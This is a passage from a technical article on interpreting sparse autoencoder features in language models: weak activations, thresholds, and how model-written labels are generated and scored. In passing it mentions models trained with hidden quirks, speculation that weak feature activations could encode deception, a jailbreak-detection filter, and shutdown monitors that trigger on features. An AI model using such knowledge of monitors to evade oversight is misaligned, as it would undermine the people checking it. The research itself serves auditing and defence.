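Alternatively, the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, much as concept cells fire less for pictures that are further in meaning from the one they respond to most. The bridge feature, for example, seemed to be weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) give a clearer example in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature's strongest activations were on mentions of atomic bombs and nuclear weapons. Texts in a lower activation band were about troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan and other international conflicts. A reader who saw only the strongest activations would label the feature "nuclear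 weapons" and miss the broader theme.

Not all weak activations are on related ideas, though. Another feature in the same model activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include two space probes, but also the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found what looks like a similar accident of spelling while repeating Anthropic's experiments on the open model Llama 3.1, and they titled their paper *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* after it. Some cases are also hard to judge from a snippet. Kerrigan and colleagues count a mention of the USS Enterprise as a misfit because it is an aircraft carrier, but the words "like something from the uss enterprise" more likely refer to the ship in *Star Trek*. Some of the students who tried the team's software asked to see whole articles for similar reasons.

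Another possibility is that the SAE fails to separate neighbouring concepts. Any activity that overlaps enough with a feature's encoder weights will activate it. Suppose a text about Alcatraz produces activity of strength 10 along an Alcatraz direction, and the bridge feature's weights overlap with that direction by 0.3. This adds 3 to the encoder's weighted sum, so with an offset of −2 the bridge feature has an activation of 1, although the text never mentions the bridge. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet does have features for Alcatraz and the Presidio whose directions are close to that of the bridge feature. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) notes that larger activations tend to go with a closer match between the model's activity and the feature's encoder weights, and concludes that a small activation probably means the feature has not detected anything.

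The overlap could also exist inside the language model, as the slight interference that comes with superposition. That interference would reach the model's later layers, whereas confusion introduced by the SAE would exist only in the researchers' measurements.

Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. If the feature represents the sights of San Francisco Bay, then an activation on Alcatraz is correct and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow. But a feature that represents the bridge and responds weakly to nearby sights would activate on much the same texts.

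One comparison suggests that part of the misfit is accidental. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained a new SAE on it. The new Arabic feature was more precise than the original at activations below 1. If weak activations reflected only related ideas or uncertainty about the text, the two features should have been about equally precise. The comparison can't show whether the difference came from the model or the SAE, because both were new.

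### Counting activations or adding them up

How well a label fits overall depends on whether each activation counts once or in proportion to its strength. Take an invented feature with 100,000 activations, of which 2% are strong, 18% medium and 80% weak:

| Band | Activations | Share that fit the label | Mean activation | Total activation | Total on texts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2,000 | 95% | 10 | 20,000 | 19,000 |
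| Medium | 18,000 | 50% | 4 | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| Weak | 80,000 | 5% | 1 | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 15% | 1.7 | 172,000 | 59,000 |

Let $q_b$ be the share of activations in band $b$, $p_b$ the band's precision and $m_b$ its mean activation. If the texts that fit are on average as strong as the others in their band, the two overall figures are

$$\text{by count}=\sum_b q_b\,p_b=15\%,\qquad \text{by activation mass}=\frac{\sum_b q_b\,m_b\,p_b}{\sum_b q_b\,m_b}=34\%.$$

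The label's measured precision depends on which activations are examined. It is about 95% for the top 20 but 5% near the median activation. Weighting texts by activation strength more than doubles the overall precision, but two thirds of this feature's total activation is still on texts that don't fit the label. The Arabic feature's label fits better, since most of that feature's total activation is on Arabic text.

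The choice of bands also affects how well a label seems to fit. Anthropic samples its examples from bands of equal width between zero and the maximum, so a reader sees as many examples of the rare strong activations as of the common weak ones. The critical forum post suggests printing each band's share of the activations beside its examples, which would take almost no work. Other researchers use deciles, which each hold a tenth of the activations. In the invented example, the top decile contains all 2,000 strong activations and 8,000 medium ones, so its precision is 59%. Deciles show how common the misfits are but can hide how well the label fits the strongest activations.

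Counting and weighting also give different answers when researchers total the activity of many features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk. For each prompt, it reports what share of the active features have quirk-related labels, and what share of the total activation those features supply. The second measure includes all of a labeled feature's activation, even when that activation is weak. If the invented feature had a quirk-related label, all of its activation would count, although only 34% occurs on texts that fit the label.

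### What small activations contribute

Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about very weak activations. They argue that the largest activations affect the model most, and they found that rounding small ones to zero can improve precision without increasing the SAE's reconstruction error much.

That error depends on squares, so it is a poor guide to how much activation rounding removes. Ignoring overlaps between features, removing an activation of 10 changes the squared error by about 100, while removing an activation of 1 changes it by about 1. If every activation in the invented example equals the mean of its band, the weak band supplies 47% of the feature's total activation but only 14% of the sum of squares. The error would therefore understate how much of the feature's activation we remove by rounding the weak band to zero.

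It is more informative to measure how much worse the language model predicts text after weak activations are set to zero. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a forum post, does this with the small model Pythia-70M. After zeroing the weak activations, the experimenters replaced the model's own activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured its prediction loss. The best of their four methods was the simplest, a single threshold for all features. It halved the number of active features per token and raised the loss by about 0.08, which means the probability of the correct token fell by roughly 8% on average.

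The experimenters reasoned that if weak activations were only noise, removing them would harm the reconstruction but not the predictions. Both got worse. This partly supports Anthropic's defence, because removing half of the active features worsened the predictions only slightly, but the removed activations did carry information that the model used. The size of the effect on normal text is uncertain because the prediction loss was already unusually high, at about 5.0, which the experimenters attribute to test passages that started mid-text.

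Weak activations also add up on a single token. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that about 21 features are active at once in GPT-2. On average, the strongest supplies about 49% of the total activation and the next about 10%. The other 19 supply only about 2% each, but together they make up around 41%, almost as much as the strongest. However, a feature that is weak compared with the others on a token may still be close to its own maximum, so these figures don't show how much of the 41% fits the labels.

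The argument that larger activations have larger effects is less secure for deep models. Bricken and colleagues say it must still hold for sufficiently small activations, because tiny changes in a layer's activity cause only tiny changes in the output. For larger activations, they rely on the idea that much of the model's processing is close to linear. However, a later neuron that is just short of switching on could turn a modest activation into a large effect. Steering experiments can't settle this because they force a feature to several times its maximum, which tests only strong activations.

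Weak activations may also be the ones an auditor most wants to understand. Templeton and colleagues note that the texts that most activate features for bias are often blunt racist screeds, and that weaker activations can sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination. An auditor who ignored weak activations would be left with the cases that are easiest to spot without a feature. A commenter on the critical forum post speculates that weak activations of several features at once could even represent deception.

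### Measurements across many features

Researchers picked the features in the examples so far. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, examined how the meaning of features changes with activation strength across SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They showed a judge four texts from the same decile of a feature's activations, plus one intruder that did not activate the feature. The judge had to identify the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

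Paulo and Belrose judged 56 features themselves and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the highest activation deciles. When language models judged, accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in the low deciles.

Weak activations therefore often have something in common, but it may not be what the label describes. If a feature's label were "nuclear weapons", four weakly activating texts about international conflict would still be easy to tell from an intruder about baseball. In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out a text from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time, so the weak texts often looked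 different from the strong ones. It picked out a text from the highest decile among four from the lowest only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the weak texts are so varied that a clear example doesn't stand out among them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both purely on-or-off and about a single thing.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to solve the problem by eliminating differences in activation strength. They worked mostly with transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. One ordinary feature was active inside Python documentation comments in the top seven deciles of activation strength, and in a wide range of other texts below that. They then trained versions in which every activation had to be exactly 0 or 1.

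The average feature became easier to interpret in the binary version, but a few features were active on a very large share of tokens and made no sense to a reader. The most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary version exceeded 10%. When the team weighted the scores by how often each feature was active, the ordinary version did slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information held in weak activations had moved into these constantly active features, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. Their evidence is mixed, because in a single run on a model about 13 times as large, the binary version scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on one test.

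The defence that large activations matter most also becomes weaker when one compares different features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured what share of the total activation each feature supplies. For feature $i$ on input $x$, this share is

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

and its average over many inputs is the feature's mean dominance. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active ones supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. So although the strongest activations of a given feature tend to fit its label best, the features that supply most of the activation tend to be the hardest to label.

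A feature's share of activation does not measure its effect on the output. Quirke and colleagues measured that effect by sorting the features of a binary transcoder into groups by interpretability score, with each group active about equally often, and removing one group at a time. Removing almost any group damaged the model's predictions by about the same amount, except for two very interpretable groups whose removal did more damage. This result is more favorable to labels than Zhang and Wang's, but it comes from one layer of one small model. It also gives no reason to think that features without good labels are unimportant.

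### Setting a threshold

One remedy is to count a feature as active only above some threshold. In the invented example, this would have the following effect:

| Activations kept | Number | Precision | Fitting activations kept | Total activation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium and strong | 20,000 | 55% | 73% | 53% |
| Strong only | 2,000 | 95% | 13% | 12% |

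The critical forum post gives the example of an operator who shuts a model down whenever its "code error" feature is active. According to the post, the feature also responds to many things that aren't errors, so there would be too many false alarms, while a higher threshold would let real errors through. If the invented feature were the alarm, using every activation would make 85% of alarms false, and using only the strong ones would miss 87% of the cases that the feature had picked up.

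Researchers set the threshold for counting a feature as active very differently. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses one value for the whole SAE, the median of all positive activations, when it measures how common each feature is. A shared value is simple, but *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports that features' maximum activations vary widely, so a shared threshold might be above one feature's maximum and below nearly all of another's activations. That paper counts a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. However, that maximum depends on a single text and tends to rise as more texts are added, which raises the threshold too.

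*BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, uses a more lenient threshold. From a feature's top 50 words, it keeps those in the top 75% of activations or above 25% of the highest value, so it discards at most a quarter of them. *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses thresholds in a safety filter for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It tries the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of each feature's activations, a number of standard deviations above the mean, and the highest activation observed. If the percentiles include tokens where the feature is inactive, a feature active on one token in 1,000 has a 99th percentile of zero, so the threshold removes none of its weak activations.

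Some SAEs learn a threshold for each feature during training. A common version is JumpReLU, which leaves a value $z$ unchanged if it is above the threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lowering the encoder's offset would also set weak activations to zero, but it would shrink the strong ones too. A commenter on the Pythia post points out that a threshold of 0.1 leaves an activation of 0.2 unchanged, while lowering the offset by 0.1 reduces it to 0.1.

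Weak activations can fail to fit the label even when an SAE limits the number of active features. The SAE that Kerrigan and colleagues used keeps only the eight strongest of its 6,144 features on each token. The lower activations of the nuclear weapons feature met this cutoff and still did not fit the label.

### Labelling each band

A researcher can describe the weak activations in the label instead of discarding them. A label for the nuclear weapons feature might read "nuclear weapons when strong, international conflict when weaker". For the invented feature, the label would also include each band's precision and share of the activations, so that nobody mistakes a description of 2% of the activations for a description of all of them. If the texts in a band have nothing visible in common, the researcher should state that in the label too.

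The theme of a band of weak activations has to come from the texts in that band. A reader who is already thinking of "Golden Gate Bridge" may see a connection to San Francisco where there is none. It is safer to label the band without looking at the strongest activations, then check whether one broader label covers both. For example, "International conflict, especially nuclear weapons" may be better than two separate labels if it also fits the activations in between.

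Measuring how often a label fits takes more texts than finding the label. If 10 of 20 texts from an activation band fit, the true share for that band could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If 50 of 100 fit, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Checking 100 texts in each of three bands would take 300 judgements per feature, compared with the 20 texts a reader skims to label the strongest activations.

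## How language models write and score labels

Nobody can check millions of features by hand at 300 judgements each, so most researchers use two language models, an explainer that writes the labels and a scorer that tests them. The choice of texts matters for both, because the explainer can only describe the examples it receives and the scorer can only detect a mistake if some of its test texts expose it.

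### From activating texts to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) describes Delphi, an open-source pipeline that has become a standard way to label SAE features. The software first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in passages of 256 tokens, and records where each feature is active. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active on these passages, compared with 5% when the passages were 1,024 tokens long.

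The software then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in a snippet, and a list after the snippet gives their activations. In one example from the prompt, the brackets enclose "over the moon", and the listed activations are 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon".

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a short description of what the snippets have in common. Its prompt includes a few solved examples, such as three snippets containing idioms, with the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The model puts its label on the last line of its answer so that the software can find it. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

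Under the prompt, the explainer can also leave out uninformative examples and should not list several possible interpretations. These instructions keep labels short, but they probably bias the explainer towards a single theme even when a feature has two. If 30 snippets came from recipes and 10 from contracts, an explainer following the instructions might well label the feature "recipes".

Most other details of the prompt made little difference. Going from 10 snippets to 40 raised the median score on one test from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 snippets did no better. Leaving out the activation values lowered the median score by 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help much either. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had reported in 2024 that such reasoning made explainers dwell on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

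### Simulating a neuron from its label

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This was the first system to label units on that scale. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five 64-token excerpts with the highest activations. Each token had an activation between 0 and 10 written beside it.

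To score the label, they gave it to GPT-4 again along with new excerpts but no activations. GPT-4 now acted as a simulator, predicting the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the true ones, and a score near 0 means the label didn't help predict the true activations.

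Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better labels than GPT-4. Polysemantic neurons partly explain the low scores, but *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's highest-confidence labels.

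*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes two checks on the score. In the first, the OpenAI team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This takes far more computation than a correlation, and the two measures agreed well enough that the team relied mostly on the correlation. The second check was whether people preferred labels with higher scores, since a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that made no sense to a person. People did prefer the higher-scoring labels, which is evidence against that possibility.

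The scores also depended on the excerpts. They were low on random text and more encouraging on a mixture of random excerpts and top ones. An invented neuron shows how large the difference can be. Take five top excerpts and five random ones, 640 tokens in all:

| Where the tokens are | Tokens | True activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top excerpts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random excerpts | 1 | 2 | 2 |
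| Random excerpts | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Random excerpts | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Everywhere else | 619 | 0 | 0 |

The label predicts the peak perfectly but misses nine of the ten weak activations. Its correlation score is 0.98 on all 640 tokens but 0.21 on the 320 random ones. Correlation depends on squared differences from the average, so a token with an activation of 10 counts about 25 times as much as a token with an activation of 2. When the top excerpts are included, the ten strong tokens almost completely determine the score.

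Random text represents the neuron's ordinary behaviour more fairly, but it is an inefficient test. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, there is a 73% chance that five random excerpts contain no active token, which leaves the correlation undefined. Adding top excerpts guarantees some activity to predict, but the score then mostly measures how well the label fits texts like those used to write it.

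The same bias affects human ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that in most studies, human raters judge only whether a description matches a neuron's highest-activating inputs. It proposes a correlation score for human ratings too.

### Detection and fuzzing

For an SAE feature, nearly every token has an activation of zero, so most of a simulator's work is predicting zeros. Paulo and colleagues give the scorer simpler tasks. In detection, the scorer receives a label and five snippets in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, brackets mark some tokens, and the scorer judges whether those are the ones that fit the label. In EleutherAI's 2024 design, two of every seven activating snippets had brackets around the wrong tokens.

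To compare ways of writing labels, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 activating snippets, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of snippets judged correctly. A label picked at random scores about 0.51, so the baseline is about 0.5 rather than 0.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because a marked "is" fits that description. But most English sentences contain such a verb, so the scorer could not use the label to identify which snippets would activate the feature, and the detection score was 0.43. Fuzzing can also be too easy. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation,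 because simulation requires identifying which part of the address activates the feature, while fuzzing only requires recognizing that the brackets are around an address.

Detection and fuzzing are both much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 snippets per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on whether the model predicts all the tokens at once or one by one. The cheaper tests also agree with human judgement about as well as simulation or better. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted particular snippets, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

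EleutherAI's "recall" is the share of activating texts that fit the label, which Gale and colleagues would call precision.

### Examples from the top or from the whole range

With a test that covers every decile, Paulo and colleagues could check whether the explainer should receive only the strongest examples. They labelled over 500 features and reported the median scores:

| Snippets given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
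|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating snippets | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from the whole range improved scores by only two to four points. On another test, which ranks snippets by their similarity to the label as measured by a small model, labels from the strongest activations did best, with 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68. These labels were better at excluding non-activating snippets but missed more of the activating ones, especially in the lower deciles, a trade-off the medians don't show.

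Showing the explainer examples from a feature's whole activation range, instead of only the top examples, can make its label better or worse. From the top examples, the explainer labelled one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. With examples from the whole range, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the heroine of a television series, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A second feature responds to food, often leftovers, and the explainer identified this from the top examples. With examples from the whole range, it instead wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54, barely better than a random label.

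Rare strong activations would explain the second failure. If only 2% of a feature's activations are strong, a random sample of 40 activating snippets will contain none of them 45% of the time. Taking four snippets from each decile hardly changes this, because the strong activations fill only a fifth of the top decile, and all four snippets from that decile will miss them 41% of the time. The explainer then receives no clear example and has to find a theme in snippets that may not share one.

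Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion about sampling. They used only the top five excerpts because adding weaker activations lowered the score, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). The two results are compatible, because each label tends to do best on the kind of text it came from. Bills and colleagues wrote labels from the strongest activations and weighted those heavily in the score, while Paulo and colleagues weighted every decile equally. EleutherAI acknowledges that scores should be expected to rise when the examples used to write a label and those used to score it come from the same distribution. Neither experiment therefore shows which label is better for every purpose. Predicting whether a feature will be active at all requires examples from the whole range of activations, but such a sample may not contain enough clear examples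 to name the feature.

Showing the explainer both top-activating examples and examples from across the activation range is a sensible compromise. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainers received up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. However, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes prompting a model with top-activating examples as the dominant approach.

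### Texts that almost fit

Labels can also be too broad. The OpenAI team noticed this in 2023, and one of its members found a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI gives the example of a similar feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

Random non-activating texts will rarely show that the label is too broad. Suppose one snippet in 2,000 contains the word "stop". A sample of 100 random snippets has about a 5% chance of including one. If it includes none, the scorer accepts every activating snippet and rejects all the others, so the broad label gets a perfect detection score. If the 100 non-activating snippets all contained "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", the scorer would wrongly accept them all and the score would fall to 50%.

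Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that are similar to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. These close negatives revealed biases in existing labelling methods that random sentences had not. The team also had the explainer write labels with several components instead of one summary, to allow for features with more than one meaning, and used a tree-based procedure to refine each label step by step. Both changes improved the labels.

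Near misses can also come from other sources. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested each label on up to 50 texts where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write counterexamples to test features that supposedly represent reasoning.

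Labels inferred from the strongest activations can be both too narrow and too broad. The buffer label missed "Buffy", which activates the feature, and it might also have covered uses of "buffer" that don't. More examples from the lower deciles would reveal the first mistake but not the second, because they all activate the feature. To find the second, an explainer also needs examples that don't activate the feature.

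Jiang and colleagues' prompt also includes ten random non-activating phrases. Comparing them with the activating phrases rules out themes that are common in all the text. If every phrase comes from a chatbot conversation, "chatbot conversation" can't be the right label. But ten random phrases are no more likely to contain a near miss than the random snippets in a detection test, so the method would not correct the label "the word 'stop'".

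Jiang and colleagues also avoided relabelling every feature. Their SAE came with 61,521 existing labels, some of them bad. To find differences between several chatbots' answers, they first ranked the features by how much their frequency differed, then relabelled only the top 200. This works well when the ranking depends only on activations. It doesn't help when a search starts from the words in the labels, because a badly labelled feature may never appear in the results.

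### Two labels for the bridge feature

An explainer model given only the 20 snippets that most strongly activate Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge feature would write "Golden Gate Bridge". If it also saw snippets from the rest of the range, including weak activations on other landmarks, it might write "landmarks, most strongly the Golden Gate Bridge". Both labels predict a strong activation for a passage about the bridge. For a passage about queues at the Eiffel Tower, the first label predicts no activation and the second predicts a weak one.

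Which label scores higher depends on the texts. Suppose that 100 activating snippets from across the range include 10 about the bridge, 50 about other landmarks and 40 about neither. Of 100 random inactive snippets, two mention a landmark, but not this bridge. If the scorer applies each label correctly, the detection scores are:

| Test snippets | "Golden Gate Bridge" | "Landmarks, most strongly the Golden Gate Bridge" |
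|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest, ten inactive on unrelated subjects | 100% | 100% |
| 100 from the whole range, 100 random inactive | 55% | 79% |
| 100 from the whole range, 100 inactive about other landmarks | 55% | 30% |

A test that uses only the snippets with the strongest activations can't separate the two labels. When the test covers the whole activation range, the broader label scores higher because it covers 60 of the activating snippets instead of 10. When the test includes near misses, the broader label scores much lower because it also covers 100 landmark snippets that don't activate the feature. An explainer could then compare the landmarks that activate the feature with those that don't. If the activating landmarks were mostly bridges and sights near San Francisco, "the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly other bridges and San Francisco sights" would be a better label than either.

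None of these scores depends on whether the words "most strongly" are correct. Detection uses only whether the feature is active, so "landmarks, least strongly the Golden Gate Bridge" would score just as well. Zhang and Wang tested this weakness with 80 invented features, each with a known rule for which scenes activate it strongly, moderately or not at all. They wrote a correct label for each feature and another that swapped strong and moderate. Their own scoring method ranked the correct label first for all 80 features, and a method that uses a few levels of strength did so for 67. Yes-or-no methods, including one similar to fuzzing, did so for at most 22. A label that describes how a feature's meaning changes with strength therefore needs to be scored with a method that takes strength into account, such as simulation.

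### Several explainers, and explainers that experiment

Different models can give the same feature different labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists three machine-written labels for one feature. The first two are about an AI assistant describing itself, while the third is about the assistant's long, bulleted explanations on any subject. A long, bulleted answer about car repair would help test these labels, since only the third predicts that the feature would be active on it.

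In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use such disagreements. They collected labels from three explainers for each of 16,384 features, scored the labels with three methods, and built an interface that directs a person to the cases most worth inspecting. They treat agreement as a sign of reliability but warn that explainers may share biases. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different companies tested each other's labels. This guards against quirks of a single model, but two models can still agree on a wrong label if they receive the same unrepresentative snippets.

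An explainer can also gather new evidence. In the 2023 work, GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its own label for a neuron, then revised the label after receiving the neuron's activations on those counterexamples. These revisions raised the scores. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that keeps several candidate labels for a feature and designs experiments to test them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activations as feedback to train the explainer itself. In one example, a feature's existing label was web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. The trained explainer narrowed the label to the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit the new label activated the feature strongly.

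Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi in *Automating interpretability with agents*. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of the small model Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 failed, seven of them because they covered the wrong range of inputs. Their agent could sample different activation strengths, write its own test sentences and revise its label. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimated $0.0002 for the labelling step. On the 27 features with scores for every method, the agent averaged 82%, slightly below Delphi's 84%.

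Labels from experts who studied the same features by hand, including their weak activations and their effects on the output, averaged only 68%, and 58% on detection alone. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were more accurate but too complicated for the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply. Earlier, Paulo and colleagues found that human labels scored about as well as those from models, so the low scores are not explained by a person having written the labels.

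One feature supports their explanation. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Delphi's score shows that nearly all the activating snippets contained "so far", so they fit the expert's label too. The scorer must therefore have misapplied the expert's label, unless "thus far" and "to date" were common in the inactive snippets, which is unlikely.

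## Why a label can score well and still be wrong

A wrong label can score as high as 95% if the test repeats whatever made the label look right. This is label confirmation, and it can come from the activating texts, the inactive texts or the scorer. A correct label can also score badly, as the expert's label for the "so far" feature probably did, but wrong labels with high scores matter more to anyone who relies on labels, because few people recheck them.

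### How a test confirms a wrong label

Researchers usually hold back some activating texts for scoring, but this helps little if both sets come from the top of the same ranking. The label for the invented lighthouse feature was written from its top 20 passages. It fits 130 of the next 180 (72%), so a test on those would seem to support it, but it fits only 50 of the remaining 800 (6%).

Random inactive texts can also be too easy to exclude, as they were for the label "the word 'stop'".

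A person or model who already has a label in mind may read ambiguous text as fitting it. "We crossed at dusk, with fog coming in from the bay" seems to describe the Golden Gate Bridge if the reader expects the bridge, but a ferry if the reader expects ferries. Suppose that of 100 activating snippets, 40 clearly fit a label, 40 might fit and 20 don't. A strict scorer accepts 40 and a lenient one accepts 80. If only 2 of 100 random inactive snippets are ambiguous, the label gets a detection score of 70% from the strict scorer and 89% from the lenient one. If 40 of the inactive snippets are ambiguous, the lenient scorer's result falls to 70%. Leniency adds 19 points in the first test only because so few of the random snippets are ambiguous.

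### Near misses

Near misses, which resemble the activating texts but leave the feature inactive, are harder to exclude. Take a feature that is active on the word "small" and nothing else. One test uses 100 activating snippets and 100 random inactive ones, 4 of which contain another word for size. The other replaces the random snippets with 100 that all contain "large", "tiny" or "huge". If the scorer applies every label correctly, and 10 of the activating snippets are about small dogs, the detection scores are:

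| Label | Random inactive snippets | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'small'" | 100% | 100% |
| "words for size" | 98% | 50% |
| "small dogs" | 55% | 55% |

The overly broad label scores almost perfectly in the first test but no better than guessing in the second. Near misses don't affect the overly narrow label, which fails because it excludes most of the activating snippets.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 metrics for the same weakness. The researchers started from the inputs that fit a neuron's correct label and added an equal number of random ones. This imitates a label that covers twice as much as it should, so a useful metric should fall. Correlation computed over all inputs fell for over 99% of neurons. When they computed it from 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, much like the mixture OpenAI used in 2023, it fell for only 60%. A detection test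 with equal numbers of active and inactive snippets estimates balanced accuracy, which fell for 54%.

The mixture often fails because most concepts are rare, and 25 random inputs seldom include one that the doubled label wrongly covers. A correlation over the whole collection doesn't have this problem. For a neuron that is simply on or off, and a correct label that fits a share $p$ of the inputs, doubling the label's coverage lowers the correlation from 1 to

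$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}}\approx 0.71 \quad\text{when } p \text{ is small,}$$

however rare the concept is. But if the concept fits one text in 1,000, someone has to judge tens of thousands of texts to find a few dozen that matter. Near misses are a cheaper way of getting those texts into the test.

Patrick Winston observed in 1970 that near misses are important for learning a concept. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that a model trained on wrong answers to science questions learned more from a multiple-choice question's own wrong options than from wrong answers taken from another question or an unrelated test. The experiment was about training rather than labels, but the result probably applies to labels too, because a scorer can reject an irrelevant text without knowing exactly where the concept ends.

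A team will mostly collect the near misses it has thought of. If it suspects that "words for size" is too broad, it will test "large" and "tiny" but may not test "small" in "small intestine". It also has to run each candidate through the model. If "tiny" activates the feature, it is evidence for the broader label rather than a near miss.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label's score also needs a baseline, because some features would be easy to label even if the model had learned nothing. The latest version of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which first appeared in 2025, provides one by comparing trained Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. The first is the model before training. The second replaces all the trained weights with random numbers that have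 the same average and spread. The third does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

They trained SAEs on every version, using 100 million tokens of web text, and picked 100 random features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so a word like "small" had a different embedding each time.

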